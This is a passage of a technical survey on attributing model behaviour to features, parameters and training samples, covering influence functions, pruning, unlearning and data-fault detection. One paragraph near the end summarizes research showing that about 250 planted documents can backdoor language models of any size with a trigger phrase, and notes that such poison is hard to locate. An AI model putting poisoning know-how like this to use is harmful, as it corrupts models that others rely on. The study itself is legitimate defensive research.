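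If a linear model has two weights and its only training point has features (1, 1) and label 2, the weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) both fit that point exactly. As in the single-patient example, the starting weights determine which fit gradient descent reaches. It reaches (1, 1) if it starts at (0, 0), and (2, 0) if it starts at (1, −1).

If we set feature 1 to zero at prediction time, the model with weights (1, 1) predicts 1, and the model with weights (2, 0) predicts 0. A model that started training at weights (−1, 1) ends at (0, 2) and still predicts 2. The influence of feature 1 is therefore 1, 2 or 0, depending on the model.

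Retraining without feature 1 gives yet another answer, an influence of 0. The remaining weight has to be 2, whatever its starting value, so the prediction stays at 2. As with ROAR, the retrained result describes the data rather than the model with weights (2, 0), which uses only feature 1.

Without the training point, the weights stay at their initial values. All three sets of initial weights predict 0 for (1, 1), so the sample's influence on this prediction is 2 in every model, even though the features' influence differs between models.

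### Rescaling a neuron

Parameters pose a further difficulty, because weights of very different sizes can produce the same function. A network with one ReLU neuron, $h = \max(0,\ 0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2)$, and output $2h$ also fits the training point. If both incoming weights are multiplied by 10 and the outgoing weight is divided by 10, the neuron's activation becomes ten times as large, but the network's output is the same for every input, since $\max(0, 10u) = 10\max(0, u)$. *Path-conditioned training* (2026) gives the general definition of this symmetry, which holds for any positive factor and any ReLU neuron.

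| | Size before | Size after | Slope of output before | Slope after | Size × slope, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each incoming weight | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Outgoing weight | 2 | 0.2 | 1 | 10 | 2 |

Rescaling reverses the ranking of the weights by size. In the original network, the smallest weight is an incoming one, and pruning it lowers the output for (1, 1) from 2 to 1. In the rescaled network, the smallest weight is the outgoing one, and pruning it lowers the output to 0. Rescaling also reverses the ranking by slope, but it doesn't change the product of size and slope, which is an argument for scores like DEL's.

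Scores for whole neurons can have the same defect. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that rescaling can arbitrarily reorder neurons ranked by the variance of their activations. Multiplying that variance by the squared size of the outgoing weights gives a score that rescaling doesn't change. *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* (2024) proposes a pruning score for single weights that is also unaffected by rescaling, because it is built from whole paths through the network.

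Weight decay removes only part of this freedom, by favoring the scale with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here gives incoming weights of about 0.84 and an outgoing weight of about 1.19. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) notes that swapping two neurons of a layer together with their weights also leaves the function unchanged, so the seventh neuron of one network has no particular counterpart in a network trained from other starting weights. Pixels have no such freedom, since swapping two of them changes the picture.

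### Influence functions near an exact fit

A small penalty on the weights avoids the zero scores that influence functions give at an exact fit, but the estimate can remain far too small. Suppose training on the same point minimizes

$$\tfrac12\,(w^\top x - 2)^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w\|^2$$

with $\lambda = 0.1$ (ridge regression). Both weights are then 2/2.1 = 0.952, and the prediction is 1.905. Without the point only the penalty remains, so the weights and the prediction go to 0. The true change is 1.905.

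The influence function estimates the change in the weights as $H^{-1}g$, where $g$ is the gradient and $H$ is the Hessian. The model's error on the point is 0.095, so $g = -0.095x$. The Hessian is $H = xx^\top + \lambda I$, and its curvature along (1, 1) is 2 + 0.1 = 2.1. The estimated change in the weights is therefore $-0.095x/2.1$, which lowers the prediction by 0.095 × 2/2.1 = 0.091. This estimate is too small by a factor of 21.

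The error comes from using a Hessian that still includes the removed point. Without the point, the Hessian is $H - xx^\top$, and

$$(H - xx^\top)\,H^{-1}x = x - x\,(x^\top H^{-1}x) = (1-h)\,x, \qquad h = x^\top H^{-1}x.$$

Dividing by $1-h$ and inverting gives

$$(H - xx^\top)^{-1}x = \frac{H^{-1}x}{1-h}.$$

The exact change is thus the influence-function estimate times $1/(1-h)$, where $h$ is the point's leverage, as in the regression with one coefficient. Here $h$ is 2/2.1 = 0.952, so the factor is 21 and the estimate of 0.0907 becomes an exact change of 1.905. The estimate is too small because it divides by the full curvature of 2.1, which includes 2 from the removed point, instead of the remaining 0.1.

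| Penalty $\lambda$ | Leverage $h$ | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 1.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.01 | 1.99 |

As the penalty shrinks, the estimate goes to 0 while the true change goes to 2. With no penalty, the correction also fails because it divides zero by zero.

Classical statisticians could usually ignore the factor because leverages were small. *TICDA* (2026) points out that the average leverage in ridge regression is below the number of features divided by the number of samples, so with 50 features and 5,000 samples it is under 1%. With fewer samples than features, leverages approach 1. *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation* (2026) traces the remedy, formulas with the reduced Hessian, back to related work of the 1970s and 1980s.

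Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, put the factor back for each sample and add up the corrected scores. They tested this with logistic regression on features from pretrained networks and on word counts, removing between 0.1% and 5% of the training data. One dataset had more features (2,048) than samples (1,800 images of dogs and fish). The corrected estimates were close to the results of refitting in nearly every case, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the change. The two methods agreed when the penalty was strong, as in the table above.

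The corrected scores are added up, so they still miss the amplification among duplicates described earlier. Rubinstein and Hopkins prove their guarantee by assuming that different samples affect nearly unrelated directions in parameter space, and duplicates violate this assumption.

When a model fits its training data exactly, it is also unclear what model removing a sample should produce. Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2025), in *Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization*, prove that any unlearning update built from loss gradients then leaves the model unchanged, apart from any noise the method adds. They also point out that the original model still minimizes the loss on the remaining samples, so unlearning cannot be defined as minimizing that loss. They define the target as the simplest model that fits the remaining samples.

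### Influence functions in wide networks

The same error occurs in neural networks. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) studies networks with one wide layer of ReLU neurons, trained with squared error and a penalty on the distance from the starting weights. Such a network behaves almost like ridge regression with the tangent kernel, so Zhang and Zhang could derive the effect of leaving out a sample.

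That effect is roughly proportional to the error on the sample of a model trained *without* it, whereas the usual influence function uses the error of the model trained *with* it. In the one-point example, these errors are 2 and 0.095, and their ratio is again 21.

Zhang and Zhang prove that the relative error of the usual estimate is at least

$$\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_{\min}+\lambda},$$

apart from a correction that is normally small. Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel table for the training data. With one training point the table is the single number 2, so the bound is 2/2.1, or 95%, which is exactly the share of the change that the estimate misses. Influence functions can therefore work in very wide networks if the penalty is large compared with $\lambda_{\min}$, and they must fail if it is small.

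The error also tends to be larger for isolated samples than for those in dense regions of the data, where many samples are similar. This is a problem because a network is most likely to memorize isolated samples, and those may be the ones a user wants to find.

Zhang and Zhang's own kernel formula predicted influence much better. They trained networks with 10,000 to 80,000 neurons on 5,000 images from two classes, then retrained them without each of the 40 most influential images in turn. The correlation between predicted and actual influence was at least 0.97 for both handwritten digits and photographs, and it was higher for wider networks.

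The theorem behind the formula gives less support for networks in use, because it requires a width that grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of samples. For 5,000 images, that is about $4 \times 10^{29}$, ignoring constant factors. The experiments show that far smaller widths can be enough, but they cover only networks with a single trained layer.

Even a correct influence score depends on when training stops. In an experiment with 40% of the labels flipped, clean training images were the most influential for most test images early in training. Mislabeled images then became the most influential, and their influence later declined.

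### How stable the subsets are across seeds

Measurements of a training sample's influence can vary with the random starting weights even when the influence itself is constant. The earlier model without a penalty shows this in its predictions for a new input, (1, 0). Starting from weights of (0, 0), it predicts 1 with the training point and 0 without it. Starting from (1, −1), it predicts 2 with the point and 1 without it. The influence is 1 in both cases. But if the run with the point starts at (0, 0) and the run without it starts at (1, −1), the measured difference is 0. Swapping the starting weights makes it 2.

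Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large this noise is. They retrained models on random subsets of the data and divided the variance due to the seed by the variance due to the choice of subset. If this ratio is $\nu$ and one averages $R$ runs per subset, the correlation between a method's predictions and the measured outputs shrinks by the factor

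$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\nu/R}}.$$

The factor is also the highest correlation that a perfect method could reach.

| Model and data | Ratio $\nu$ | Best possible correlation, 1 run | Best possible correlation, 5 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

For the image network, the random seed matters more than the choice of training data, so a low score on CIFAR-10 with few retrainings is weak evidence against an attribution method. The two language models are less noisy, probably because fine-tuning usually starts from the same pretrained weights. Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

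Influence scores also vary with the order of the training data. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *f-INE*, trained a small network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the first two samples of one class. A sample had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower one when it came second. Influence functions, TRAK and TracIn each selected rather different samples when the order of the data changed.

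Panda and colleagues propose to define influence as a statistical test of how easily one can tell training runs that include a sample from runs that don't. The average effect of removing the sample is not enough to determine this. Suppose removing one sample always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, and removing another raises it by 1 point in a tenth of runs. The average effects are equal, but somebody who retrains once should remove the first sample, while somebody who retrains many times and keeps the best model gains more from removing the second.

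For features, correlated inputs are the main source of instability. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, retraining with another seed can change which feature ranks as most important in 68% of 77 public datasets. In the paper's example of a credit model, the main reason for a decision switches between income and the ratio of debt to income. Averaging the scores over 25 or more models reduces such reversals to below 1%, but interchangeable features are then reported as tied. In the one-point example, averaging (2, 0) and (0, 2) gives the tie (1, 1).

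Influence estimates are usually more stable for groups of items than for single items. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared four separately trained versions of several vehicle-routing networks. Pairs of versions agreed on the most important location about half the time. They agreed on the most important family of features 95% to 99% of the time for one type of network, but only about 63% of the time for some others. The gain was smaller for training samples in *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), where the stability of influence rankings rose from 0.85 for single training tasks to 0.91 for groups of tasks produced by the same mechanism.

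Comparing parameter subsets across seeds makes most sense when the runs start from the same weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) found that reinforcement learning left most of a language model's parameters practically unchanged. Two runs from the same base model with different seeds each changed 36.7% of the parameters. About 60.5% of the parameters changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the data, seed and algorithm all differed, the overlap was still more than twice what chance would give. The base model therefore partly determines which parameters change, but about two fifths of the subset in the seed experiment differed between runs.

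Low overlap may mean very little when training runs don't share starting values. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) trained adapters, small sets of added weights, to predict brain activity. The adapter weights from two seeds were nearly unrelated (cosine similarity 0.026), but their effects on the predictions correlated at 0.934. Part of each adapter starts at random values and hardly changes during training, so the weights would look unrelated whatever the adapters computed.

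### A fault of the methods or a fact about the model

Some researchers treat unstable subsets as an estimation problem. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) studies EAP-IG, which finds different circuits when given a new sample of prompts from the same source. An improved method, CEAP, reduced these differences, and its circuits reproduced the model's behavior about as well as EAP-IG's. *Certified Circuits* (2026) repeated its search 40 times with different seeds on 100 classes of images. Even for the least stable class, any two circuits overlapped by more than 95%.

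Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, defend influence functions in a similar way. Critics had observed that the estimates fail to predict the result of retraining without one sample. They argue that this test is valid but noisy, because removing one sample barely shifts the distribution of possible models and a single retraining cannot reveal the shift. They also prove that influence functions do not need a loss with a unique minimum. Under certain assumptions, the functions approximate how the whole distribution shifts, except along flat directions, in which the parameters can change without changing the training loss.

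The opposing view is that several subsets can be equally correct. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examined networks small enough to list every candidate circuit, and found several that reproduced the network's behavior without error. *The Attribution Impossibility* makes the same claim about rankings of correlated features. Models can also remain different internally after their behavior has nearly converged. *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026) gave the two networks in each of 20 pairs different training histories, then applied 10,000 identical updates to both. Their average accuracies were 98.6% and 98.5%, but the networks still disagreed on 2.7% of predictions, and their internal representations differed measurably.

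The two sides are partly measuring different things. Both circuit studies on the methods' side kept the trained model fixed and repeated the search. If the result still varies, the search causes the variation, and a better one can help. But even if a search always returns the same subset, other subsets may work too. In the four-neuron network from earlier, a search that always tests the neurons in the same order would return $\{h_3, h_4\}$ every time, although $\{h_1, h_2\}$ works equally well.

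*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) is harder to assign to either side. For one model and one task, it varied defensible analysis choices, such as how to ablate a component and which metric to use. The resulting circuits were more alike than random circuits of the same size, but almost unrelated in function. Some of that variation may be error, but different ways of ablating a component also measure different things.

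The one-point example contains both kinds of problem. The missing factor of 21 is an error in the influence function, which an exact formula avoids. The choice between weights (1, 1) and (2, 0) is a different problem, because the data favor neither. An added rule, such as taking the minimum-norm solution or averaging over seeds, can settle the choice, and both of these rules make the two features equally important. That describes the data reasonably well, but it is wrong about a deployed model with weights (2, 0), which ignores feature 2.

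## Which subset serves which purpose

Mehta lists four uses for subsets: associating features with an outcome, making models smaller, unlearning, and fairness. Other common purposes are explaining single predictions, finding faults in the training data, and training on less data. Each purpose requires a different kind of subset and a different test.

| Purpose | Kind of subset | Property needed | Test of success |
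|---|---|---|---|
| Explain one prediction | Features of that input | Sufficient, or necessary if the question is what would change the prediction | Keep or remove the whole subset, state the filler, and run the model |
| Link measurements to a disease or group | Features across a dataset | An association that differs between groups | Significance test that allows for the search, then a repeat with new people |
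| Make a model smaller | Parameters | Sufficient | Accuracy of the smaller model on new data |
| Unlearn chosen samples | Parameters to update | Necessary for what the model learned from those samples, but not for the rest | Comparison with models retrained without the samples |
| Find faults in the training data | Training samples | Necessary, as a set, for the unwanted behavior | Retraining without the set, and again without an equally large random set |
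| Train on less data | Training samples | Representative of the dataset | Accuracy of a model trained on the subset |
| Improve fairness | Samples that form a subgroup | Representative of that subgroup | Error rate on new members of the subgroup |

### Scan statistics and early Alzheimer's disease

Two groups can have the same average on every measurement and still differ in how the measurements relate to one another. In *Finding Differentially Covarying Needles in a Temporally Evolving Haystack*, Mehta, Kim and colleagues (2017) looked for such differences among 114 cognitively healthy people with a family history of Alzheimer's disease. Brain scans measured the amount of amyloid, a protein that accumulates in the disease, in 16 regions and provided two measures of nerve-fiber structure in each of 48 regions. These add up to 112 features, although the paper reports 108. The data also included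 cognitive test scores.

The groups' average test scores hardly differed, so the team instead compared covariances, which measure how strongly two features rise and fall together. They wanted to know whether the covariances change over time differently for, say, men and women. With 112 features there are 6,216 pairs to compare, far more than there are people, so the search considers only certain subsets.

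1. Connect the features in a graph. Two features get an edge if they are still related after accounting for all the others.
2. List the candidate subsets. Each candidate is a ball, which contains every feature within a given number of steps from a central one. In a test on smoking rates, the graph was a map of the US states with an edge for each shared border, and one ball consisted of Louisiana and its three neighbors. A graph of 112 features with a diameter of ten has at most 1,120 balls, compared with about $5 \times 10^{33}$ subsets.
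3. Fit a trend for each group and ball. A straight line won't do, because it can lead to impossible covariances. If a variance falls from 4 to 1 between two visits, a straight line predicts −2 for the third. The method fits a geodesic, the counterpart of a straight line in the curved space of valid covariance matrices, which predicts 0.25. It then moves the two groups' slopes to a common reference point and computes their squared difference, $D_R$.
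4. Correct for size. A ball $R$ with more edges has a larger $D_R$ by chance alone, and small balls are more numerous, so the best of them is more likely to have a high score by luck. With $|E(R)|$ edges in the ball and $|E|$ in the whole graph, the scan statistic is

$$T^* = \max_R \left(\frac{D_R - |E(R)|}{\sqrt{|E(R)|}} - 2\sqrt{\log\frac{|E|}{|E(R)|}}\right).$$

5. Compare the result with a single threshold, which $T^*$ exceeds in only a chosen share of datasets, such as 5%, when the groups do not differ at all. If $T^*$ is higher, report the best ball, discard the balls that overlap with it, and repeat with the rest.

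In a graph with 200 edges, the second term in step 4 subtracts 4.3 from the score of a ball with 2 edges but only 2.4 from the score of a ball with 50 edges.

Using one threshold for the maximum limits the chance of any false finding to 5%, however many balls the scan covers. But this holds only if the groups don't differ anywhere, which statisticians call weak control. If one pair of features truly differs, a large ball that contains the pair can also pass the threshold, even though its other features are irrelevant. A reported subset is therefore evidence that something in it differs between the groups, but much weaker evidence about each feature. The 5% limit also applies to each scan separately. Three independent scans, one for each way of dividing the participants, would have a 14% chance of at least one false finding.

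When Mehta and colleagues tested all features together, they found no significant difference for any scientifically interesting division of the participants, probably because of dilution. Suppose each pair adds a random amount with a mean of 1 to the squared difference. Over 6,216 pairs, the total varies by about 111 from chance alone, so a real difference that adds 30 would be hard to detect. Over a subset of three pairs, the total varies by only about 2.4, so the same 30 would be easy to detect.

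The strongest difference the scan found between men and women involved a test of verbal learning and the fiber structure of the left cingulum, a bundle that runs through the middle of the brain. Earlier work that looked only at the cingulum's fiber measures had found no difference between the sexes. A second scan compared carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, with people at lower risk. It selected two tests of attention and eight amyloid measurements. With age, the covariances between test scores and amyloid moved from strongly negative toward zero in the low-risk group and became increasingly positive in carriers.

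The third scan is less informative. It divided people by their average amyloid level and, with a dense graph, selected 15 of the 16 amyloid regions. This result is close to circular, since those regions had defined the groups. With a sparser graph, it selected fiber measures from pathways that control movement, one amyloid region, and a test that depends partly on motor speed.

In simulations with 50 features, 5 of which truly differed, the method detected the difference in 75% of runs with 20 samples per group and in 99% with 50 per group. With 15 differing features, the rates were 29% and 80%. The Alzheimer's findings still need to be repeated in other people, as the paper says. *A Functional Perspective on the Conditional Covariance Comparison Problem in Dementia Analysis* (Guan and Gangopadhyay, 2025) presents a more recent method for finding when two groups differ rather than which features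 do. It estimates the two groups' covariances at any given value of a variable such as age and tests whether they are the same there.

These subsets describe people rather than a predictive model. A network trained to diagnose the disease might ignore the cingulum and still be accurate, so a scan of this kind and an ablation of the network's inputs cannot replace each other.

### Pruning and lottery tickets

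Making a model smaller requires a sufficient subset of its parameters, even if other subsets would work as well. The simplest form of pruning deletes the weights closest to zero. Frankle and Carbin's *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) prunes a trained network this way, resets the remaining weights to their values before training, and trains the network again, usually over several rounds. In small image networks, subnetworks with less than a fifth of the weights matched the accuracy of the full network. They did worse when the remaining weights got new random starting values, so a "winning ticket" consists of both the connections and their starting values. Finding one this way takes more computation than ordinary training because the full network has to be trained first.

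A similar result exists for language models. In the reinforcement learning work discussed earlier, Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the parameters that a full run had changed, and got the same accuracy and almost the same final weights. Here too, one has to complete the full run to learn which parameters to train.

Repeated training takes too much compute for most large language models, so methods for them usually prune once, after training. Frantar and Alistarh's *SparseGPT* (2023) removed half the weights of a model with 175 billion parameters and adjusted the rest to compensate, and the model predicted text almost as well as before. *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) skips the adjustment and scores each weight by its size times the typical size of the activation it multiplies. A weight of 2 on an activation of about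 0.1 scores 0.2, and a weight of 0.5 on an activation of about 3 scores 1.5, so the smaller weight is kept. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, rises as predictions get worse. Removing half the weights of LLaMA-7B raised it from 5.68 to 7.26 with this score, but to 17.29 when weights were scored by size alone.

One can also shrink a model without selecting a subset. Mehta replaces large tables of weights with products of small ones, called tensor trains, before training starts. For recognizing actions in film clips, a version with 1,864 parameters did about as well as a standard tensor train with 3,104. Ordinary fully connected layers would have needed millions.

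A subset that preserves accuracy may not explain anything, even if it is small. Accuracy is an average, so the full and pruned models can each classify 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and still disagree on 200 images. Retraining after pruning may also teach the smaller network a different way of doing the task. When several subsets are sufficient, pruning returns only one of them. For the four-neuron network described earlier, it could return either the pair that compares the inputs or the pair that counts them. The subset may also be too large to understand, since half of a model with 7 billion parameters is still 3.5 billion numbers.

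### Unlearning when a model fits exactly

With unlearning, the person who asks for deletion has already chosen the training samples. What remains is to find a change to the parameters that has the same result as retraining without them. Mehta uses a standard called $(\epsilon, \delta)$-forgetting. Let $A$ be the training procedure, $U$ the unlearning procedure, $S$ the training data and $z'$ the sample to delete. Then, for every set $W$ of possible models,

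$$\Pr\big[U(A(S), z') \in W\big] \le e^{\epsilon}\,\Pr\big[A(S \setminus \{z'\}) \in W\big] + \delta.$$

Both probabilities come from the randomness in training and unlearning. Suppose 1% of retrained models would output a certain patient's address. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, at most 1.2% of unlearned models may do so. Mehta's definition requires only this inequality, while a two-sided version also requires it with the two probabilities swapped.

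L-FOCI and DEL both rely on the gradient of the loss, which is zero when a model fits every sample exactly. For the squared error $\frac12(f-y)^2$, that gradient is the error $f - y$ times the gradient of the model's output. At an exact fit the error is zero, but the output gradient generally isn't, and it still shows which parameter changes would alter a prediction.

Block and colleagues use the output gradient to approach their target, the simplest model that fits the remaining data. They look for the change $\Delta$ to the current parameters $\theta^*$ that makes the sum of squared weights as small as possible without altering the predictions on the remaining samples:

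$$\min_\Delta\; \|\theta^* + \Delta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla f(\theta^*, x_i)^\top \Delta = 0 \;\text{ for every remaining } x_i.$$

For example, in the two-sample model from earlier, with samples (1, 0) and (1, 1) and weights (2, 1), deleting (1, 0) requires keeping the prediction for (1, 1) fixed. The output gradient for (1, 1) is (1, 1), so the weights can change only by multiples of (1, −1). Of the weights this allows, (1.5, 1.5) has the smallest sum of squares, and minimum-norm retraining without (1, 0) gives the same weights.

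The answer is always exact for linear models, but for other networks the condition preserves the predictions only approximately and only for small changes. The practical algorithm, MinNorm-OG, therefore penalizes the size of the change, $\Delta$, and alternates this step with ordinary training on the remaining data to restore the fit. It requires some of the remaining samples but none of the deleted ones.

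In one test, a small network was trained on correct points from a sine curve and on poisoned points, all with the value 1.5, that distorted the curve it learned. Each method was then used to make the network unlearn the poisoned points. The table gives the median, over 20 trials, of the largest gap between the network's output and the sine curve.

| Passes through the data | Raise the loss on deleted points | Train on remaining points | The same, with a penalty on large weights | MinNorm-OG |
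|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.56 | 3.38 | 3.38 | 1.89 |
| 100 | 27.7 | 1.85 | 1.67 | 1.07 |
| 1,000 | 1,700 | 1.58 | 1.29 | 0.84 |

MinNorm-OG does best throughout, but a gap of 0.84 is large. A sine curve stays between −1 and 1, so a network that always output 0 would have a gap of only 1.

Another test used colored images of the digits 0 and 1. In the remaining data, color alone was enough to identify the digit, so a retrained network would learn color and ignore shape. With 1% of the remaining data and five passes, MinNorm-OG made the original network classify images by color with 100% accuracy, while the next best method reached 90%. With ten passes, two other methods also reached 100%. Unlearning is supposed to reproduce the retrained model, including its faults, so the target in this test is a network that relies on a shortcut.

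### Wider networks and two goals of unlearning

Alon and Dar (2025), in *How Does Overparameterization Affect Machine Unlearning of Deep Neural Networks?*, found that unlearning worked best in wide networks that fit their training data perfectly. They varied the width of three image networks from 1% to 100% of their standard width and tuned each unlearning method separately for every width. ResNet-18 began to fit all of CIFAR-10 at 20% of its standard width, and all of a set of face images at 11%.

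This boundary differs from the point where the number of parameters equals the number of samples. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters at full width, and that number is roughly proportional to the square of the width. At a tenth of the width, where it counts as underparameterized in this study, it still has about 110,000 parameters for at most 50,000 images.

The study distinguishes two goals. For privacy, the error on the deleted samples should equal the error on new samples from the same classes, so that nobody can tell which samples were in the training data. For bias removal, the error on the deleted samples should be as high as possible, because the model learned something unwanted from their labels. The study tests three methods. SCRUB and NegGrad push the network away from its answers on the deleted samples, while the third method trains only on the remaining data, with a penalty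 that drives weights to zero.

Wide networks gave the best combination of low test error and success at either privacy or bias removal, with one exception. The method that never uses the deleted samples failed at bias removal, especially in wide networks, which had fitted the biased samples perfectly. Some narrow networks did well on privacy, but mainly because they had memorized little.

To see why width helps, Alon and Dar compared each network's decisions before and after unlearning on 300 flat slices through the space of possible images, with 5,625 points per slice. Wide networks could change their decisions close to the deleted samples without changing them elsewhere. Narrow networks changed their decisions less near those samples and more elsewhere.

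These results look incompatible with the proof by Block and colleagues that updates built from loss gradients achieve nothing at an exact fit. I think the explanation lies in the loss, but

 neither study tests this. The proof assumes that the loss is at its minimum once the predictions are right. Alon and Dar's networks used cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as a network becomes more confident in the correct class and never quite reaches zero. A network can therefore classify every training image correctly and still have small gradients, and a method that takes many steps can build on them.

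MinNorm-OG also ignores the deleted samples, yet it reduced the effect of poisoned points more than competing methods did. The two papers measure success differently. Block and colleagues want the model that retraining would give, which may still classify many deleted samples correctly. Under the bias-removal goal, each of those correct classifications counts as a failure.

### Skipping samples with little influence

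Unlearning a training sample may not be worth the effort if the sample hardly affected the model. In *When unlearning is free*, Kleiman, Fisher and colleagues (2025) estimate the influence of every training sample and set aside a chosen share with the lowest scores. They then run an existing unlearning method on the other samples only, which excludes the low-scoring samples from both the set to forget and the retained data on which the method continues to train.

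The scores were checked by retraining networks without the low-scoring examples and testing whether the new networks still classified those examples correctly. With the best of the scoring methods, they did so for about 5,000 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10 and for about 8,000 examples from a reading test.

Removing low-scoring samples from both the data to forget and the data to keep cut the running time by up to about 50%. Removing them only from the data to forget cut the average time by 14%, from 144.5 to 124.3 seconds, when the request was to forget a whole CIFAR-10 class, and by 3.5% for subclasses of CIFAR-100.

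Computing the influence scores can take far longer than this saves. On one high-end graphics processor, the slowest method took 25,537 seconds for CIFAR-10, about seven hours. At 20 seconds saved per request, recovering that time would take about 1,260 class deletions. A simpler score, based on how small each sample's gradient stays during training, adds almost no time, but it can be computed only if those gradients were recorded during training.

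The privacy tests showed no clear harm from skipping the lowest 60%. An attack that predicts from the loss whether an image was in the training data was right 50.9% of the time after full unlearning and 50.7% after skipping (chance is 50%). Kleiman and colleagues also used a score from a 2023 unlearning competition, which estimates $\epsilon$ for each deleted sample by comparing many unlearned models with many retrained ones. The score was 0.0191 with full unlearning and 0.0213 with skipping (higher is better), a difference within the margin of error.

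These are averages over many samples, so they could hide a failure for one person whose samples are redundant. If someone asks for the deletion of 20 nearly identical photographs, the method might skip all 20, even though removing them together could change the network's predictions. The supporting theory doesn't rule this out, because it adds up individual influences and assumes the loss has a single minimum. It would be safer to estimate the influence of each person's data as a group before skipping any of it.

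### Finding faults in the training data

Ranking samples by their influence on their own predictions is useful for choosing which samples to review but not which to delete, because rare but correct samples rank near the top along with mislabeled ones. Suppose 20 of 1,000 scans have wrong labels and 30 show a rare form of a disease, and all 50 rank at the top. Someone who reviews those 50 will find every error, and 40% of the scans they review will be mislabeled, compared with the 2% expected in a random sample. Deleting all 50 without review would also remove every example of the rare form from the training data.

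Poisoned data are harder to find this way, because an attacker can add many samples that have the same effect. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents designed to create a backdoor, so that the models would produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. A hundred of these documents did not work reliably, but about 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest.

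These training runs also suggest that if an attacker had planted 500 such documents, removing any one of them, or even 200, would probably leave the backdoor in place. Someone searching for the cause would find it only by removing most of them together. Because the researchers planted the documents themselves, the study shows how large a harmful subset has to be but not how to find one.

For behavior that nobody planted, the clearest check is to retrain without the suspected samples. Habibi and colleagues did this for refusals, and Chen and colleagues did it for induction heads. Only Chen's team also removed a random set of the same size for comparison.

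### When the most similar samples are not the cause

A natural reaction to an unwanted output is to search the training data for similar samples and delete them. Suppose a model with a single weight predicts a dose from one measurement. Three training patients have a measurement of 1 and a correct dose of 1. A fourth has a measurement of 5 and should have a dose of 5, but somebody entered 15. The least-squares slope is

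$$\frac{3 \times (1 \times 1) + 5 \times 15}{3 \times 1^2 + 5^2} = \frac{78}{28} \approx 2.79,$$

so a new patient with a measurement of 1 gets a dose of 2.79 instead of 1.

| Samples deleted | Predicted dose for the new patient |
|---|---|
| None | 2.79 |
| The three most similar patients | 3.00 |
| The patient with the wrong entry | 1.00 |

Only the three patients most similar to the new patient lowered the prediction, and deleting them makes the prediction worse. The patient who caused the error is the least similar to the new patient.

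Mehta points out that deleting similar samples can be effective for a nearest-neighbor classifier, which copies its answer from the closest training samples, but not for models that learn richer representations. Even when similar samples are responsible for a prediction, deleting a few may not be enough to change it. Kleiman and colleagues removed small groups of food photographs from the training set and retrained the network. The more closely the removed photographs resembled the remaining ones, the more often the retrained network still classified them correctly.

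For language models, Barez and colleagues distinguish OLMoTrace, which searches the training data for passages that match the output word for word, from gradient-based methods, which estimate the influence of training samples on the output. A word-for-word match is good evidence that the text was in the training data, which is what matters for a copyright claim or a leaked address, but much weaker evidence that the model would have answered differently without that passage.
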